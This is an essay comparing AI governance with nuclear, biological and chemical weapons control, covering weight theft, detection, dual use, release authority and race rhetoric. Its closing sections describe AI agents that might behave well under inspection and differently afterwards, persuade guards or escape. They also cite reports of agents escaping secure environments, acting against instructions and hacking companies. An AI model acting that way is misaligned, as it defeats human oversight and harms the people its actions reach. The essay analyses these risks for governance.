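Model weights are most like software exploits in how they can be copied, and next most like pathogens. A thief with one vial of a pathogen can grow as much as they like, although cultures sometimes mutate or die. Plutonium is a poor match because it can't be copied. Someone who steals four kilograms has half of the IAEA's significant quantity and may not be able to build a bomb, so protecting the rest still helps. With weights or a live culture, the theft of the first copy does nearly all the damage, so guarding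 the other 99 out of 100 achieves very little. A thief does need chips to run the stolen model, which limits how many attacks they can make at once.

AI is most like biological weapons when it comes to detection, because stored model weights are about as hard to find as a vial of bacteria. Training a frontier model is easier to notice because it takes a large building full of chips, which makes it more like running a uranium enrichment plant. But IAEA inspectors can detect hidden nuclear work by swabbing surfaces for uranium particles, and training a model leaves no similar residue.

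Outsiders may also fail to notice when a developer achieves a dramatic new AI ability. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft caught particles from the first Soviet bomb on paper filters, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters to detect the first superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

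In combining peaceful and harmful uses, AI most resembles the precursors of chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make inks and textile dyes as well as mustard gas. Nuclear technology has a clearer boundary between civilian and military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, whereas the same AI system could help a scientist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This slightly overstates how clear the nuclear boundary is, because France separates plutonium for use in its power stations. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model is peaceful or harmful.

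The number of holders changes faster for AI than for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Herzog (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 alone, and two built by governments. Software exploits are the best comparison for how AI spreads. Only the finder can use a newly found flaw until someone publishes it, and then anybody can. Frontier AI abilities have recently spread in the same way within months.

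How a model leads to harm depends on the kind of attack. In a cyberattack, the model can produce the exploits itself, and when one flaw is repaired it can look for another. In a biological attack, its role is closer to that of an expert adviser, since somebody still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work. A contagious virus is the closest match for an AI system that acts by itself, because it keeps spreading without further action by the attacker. But an AI agent can also plan a series of steps and change them when one fails, which a virus can't do.

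Fissile material, the most popular comparison, isn't the best fit on any of the six features. It is a better comparison for chips than for model weights. Nuclear weapons are a better guide to the possible scale of harm from AI than to how to prevent it.

### What Hatz found in 43 studies

Most people who look to older weapons for lessons about AI have looked to nuclear weapons. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, followed up their references, and selected 43 works. Each had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, technology or theory. Hatz excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations for AI, or were about extending existing law to military AI.

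The 43 works cover four problem areas. Some examine the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew a bomb was possible and governments were first trying to control it. Others draw on the Cold War to discuss deterrence and rivalry between states. A third group covers international institutions, especially the IAEA, and the newest covers what domestic regulators could learn from the rules for nuclear power stations. Hatz found this newest group fairly optimistic that proven rules could be adapted.

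Hatz argues that the comparison has three uses that don't depend on a close likeness between the technologies, though critics often dismiss it because they differ so much. One is that it supplies concepts. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

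The nuclear comparison also shows how proposals for international control can fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to see similar AI proposals in the same way. The comparison also makes bold options easier to discuss. American officials once considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb, so an international monopoly over AI chips is at least worth debating.

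Hatz's selection criteria make this finding less surprising. They probably excluded many writers who think the analogy is useless, because such writers have little reason to study a nuclear treaty closely and draw recommendations from it. The three uses are still real. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear history in this way, and its advice is good whether or not AI chips resemble centrifuges. It advises people who want to verify limits on AI to avoid worst-case thinking and to start the technical work before the politics looks promising.

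### What a developer needs from a comparison

Before borrowing a rule from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons control, a security chief choosing rules for next month needs to know, beyond concepts and warnings, what makes that rule work and whether the same is true of their AI model.

The two-person rule depends only on how people behave, so it applies to engineers as well as to missile crews. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda similarly thinks that checking staff reliability is a sound principle for sensitive uses of AI, although the nuclear programmes have had lapses.

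The IAEA's "significant quantity" thresholds work because physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. Panda doubts that anyone can set an equivalent threshold of computing power for dangerous AI, since how dangerous a system is also depends on its data, training methods and design. High-containment laboratories remain the better precedent for testing new models.

For a developer to borrow a rule from another field, AI needs to resemble that field only in the feature the rule depends on. Hatz's finding and the critics' complaint are both right, but about different tasks. Overall resemblance matters much less than people on either side tend to assume, so a developer can take one rule from nuclear bases, another from virology and a third from software security.

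People who agree that AI could be catastrophic can still disagree about how to regulate it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Altman all wanted rules for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, but each modelled his proposal on a different body. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block releases. Hassabis wanted an equivalent of FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to police brokers under federal supervision, and would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an IAEA for AI, led by the United States, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

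The aviation agency, FINRA and the IAEA each rely on a feature of their field that AI may lack. The aviation agency can approve an aircraft design once because later aircraft of that type are built to match, whereas AI developers keep changing their models. FINRA has power over brokers because most of them can't do business with the public unless they belong to it. The IAEA can count nuclear material, but Altman's forum would rely on the wish to use American models, so it takes more from the IAEA's reputation than from its method.

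### A general-purpose technology

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) concludes that AI is "not a weapon at all" and rejects the nuclear model for three reasons. First, AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no ingredient that a group of countries can withhold as they withhold plutonium, because chips get smuggled and competitors eventually learn to make them. Third, AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. An old AI model is merely less useful than a new one, whereas even a crude, old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's position.

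A generally useful technology can still do harm in war. An OpenAI paper on international security gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let ships find their longitude. Its makers designed it for commercial navigation, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The paper suggests that the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together, may be the closest precedent for AI.

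Chemistry is a better reply because it has about as many uses as any technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals and their precursors unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A factory can make thiodiglycol for ink, but above a certain amount it has to declare the chemical and may have to admit inspectors. Tiered access applies the same reasoning by restricting only a model's most dangerous abilities. Horowitz and Kahn's first objection is therefore a strong argument against treating all AI like plutonium, but a fairly weak one against taking special care with a WMD-class model.

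They do consider whether AI could help unskilled people make such weapons. In June 2025 they were unsure whether the danger was real, and compared AI with having more physics PhDs, which also makes weapons easier to acquire. "We don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons," they wrote. But since 2007 Britain has required many foreign students to get government clearance before starting postgraduate work in subjects that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A model can also advise thousands of people at once, which no graduate can. For hacking, the uncertainty had largely gone by December 2026, by which time OpenAI's models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated network.

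Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing about withholding ingredients. They say export controls delay competitors but can't stop a technology from spreading, which agrees with the evidence on open models. Their point that AI's value increases gradually is also a problem for capability thresholds, because a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. Safeguards should therefore increase in steps before the threshold as well as at it.

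Their alternatives would also demand a lot of developers. One model they recommend is the US Food and Drug Administration, which generally refuses to let a company sell a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Frontier developers face nothing that strict in American law.

### No shared shock

Nuclear controls followed Hiroshima, and many critics doubt that governments will agree on comparable controls for AI without a similar disaster. Klyman and Piliero list the absence of mass deaths from AI among the main differences between the technologies. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research, who thought the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons were well understood while those of AI remained uncertain. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead change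 the world gradually, as electricity did.

Hiroshima didn't lead to agreement quickly, though. The Baruch Plan failed within months, and countries didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without a public catastrophe to force the decision. But that treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Governments can evidently agree to act on a danger they haven't experienced, but they may not agree to inspections.

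A developer can guard its own weights, and a national government can act, without waiting for international agreement. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The lack of a shock also makes it harder for a company's managers to justify expensive precautions, because their investors have never seen the harm.

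The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* argues for comparing AI to nuclear winter rather than to a nuclear strike. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The comparison is meant for slow, tangled harms such as disinformation and loss of trust, and it fits them reasonably well. But it would be a bad guide for a company whose model might help someone start an epidemic, because a single release could be enough.

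### Who decides on a release

Gibbons thinks three parts of the analogy have received too little attention: command and control, safety, and talk of a new Manhattan Project. On command and control, she compares the heads of frontier developers with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Unlike a launch, an executive's decision to release a model doesn't kill anyone within half an hour, but people who misuse the model could later harm millions. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Gibbons thinks the comparison is helpful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

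Her argument is, if anything, too cautious. The usual defence of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is that missiles could arrive before a committee had met. No AI company has to decide on a release in half an hour, so a developer that takes the comparison seriously has less excuse than the White House for leaving the decision to one person.

Since 1968, American warhead designers have had to show that if a warhead's explosive is set off at any single point, the chance of a significant nuclear yield is no more than one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Klyman and Piliero describe another nuclear safeguard, permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other had it. AI has no equivalent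 yet, but if one were invented, it would be well worth sharing.

Gibbons also cites a *Foreign Affairs* article on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy. According to the article, nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of an ability that anyone can use and improve. This seriously weakens the comparison with warheads, which governments have never offered to the public.

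Nuclear history includes something a little like the release of model weights. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States spread reactor technology and published a great deal of nuclear science. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research and that used American heavy water. But suppliers dealt with one government at a time, over years, whereas a developer can publish weights to the whole world in an afternoon. The *Foreign Affairs* criticism is much weaker against the other comparisons, because people publish exploits and the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses.

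### Whether the comparison encourages a race

American officials often use the nuclear analogy as a reason to hurry. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the contest "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a Department of Energy post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN."

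The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. People who start a dangerous project because of a rival may find it hard to stop even when the rival turns out to be far behind.

It is harder to show that the comparison causes the race. Companies compete for customers anyway, and officials who already want to beat China may use the comparison because it is rousing. Hatz reports broad agreement among scholars that competition in AI as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI isn't a specific weapon. Participants at the February meeting added that the Manhattan Project comparison hides the fact that private companies, not the government, build most of these systems.

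In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a political group that supports AI regulation, wants the United States and China to make AI safety a shared priority. The comparison with weapons can support that view too, since the Cold War also produced hotlines, test bans and inspections.

Developers have some influence over how governments respond to a model, because they choose what to compare it to. Calling it a nuclear weapon encourages a government to want more and better ones. Saying that staff must handle it like anthrax does not, because few people think a large stock of anthrax makes a country great. The anthrax comparison is also more accurate in two ways, since model weights, like anthrax, are easier to copy and harder to detect than nuclear weapons.

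### A weapon with aims of its own

AI may be more dangerous than a nuclear weapon in one respect, though the critics have mostly argued that it is less dangerous, or dangerous in a more ordinary way. The Modern War Institute's essay points out that nuclear weapons have nothing like the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping an AI's aims compatible with those of the people responsible for it. Even the doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was a simple device. AI safety requires controlling people, as nuclear security does, but also controlling a system that might outwit them.

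An AI agent with a reason to evade control could deliberately behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards, persuade a guard to open the door, or escape and adapt. Plutonium can't do any of this, and although pathogens escape and evolve, which is why laboratories contain them, they don't plan to. Some of the people working on the strongest internal models already report misleading reasoning from them.

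Hyams describes news reports of agents that acted against instructions, escaped from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. These cases are good evidence that agents can cause harm nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence that agents have lasting aims, since an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may have no aim beyond that task. Whether an agent has lasting aims affects how hard it would be to stop, but its victims need protection either way.

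*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Nobody can measure such a probability, and other experts would put it far lower. While defending Anthropic's efforts, Hubinger also said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That statement is easier to assess because it concerns work he knows.

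Suppose, for illustration, that theft and misuse of a model each have a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe in a given year, and the model's own conduct has a 1% chance. A developer that copies the rules for older weapons might use secure storage, vetting and customer checks to cut the risks from theft and misuse by 90%. If those measures leave the model's conduct unchanged, the total risk falls from about 5% to 1.4%, and the model's conduct accounts for roughly 70% of what remains.

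Some weapons safeguards help against a misbehaving model. Isolated networks limit what it can reach, and a second person may notice what the first missed. But these safeguards can't show what the model would do with more freedom. A developer would therefore need good evidence about the model's aims as well as its abilities, and would have to keep the model confined or switched off until then.
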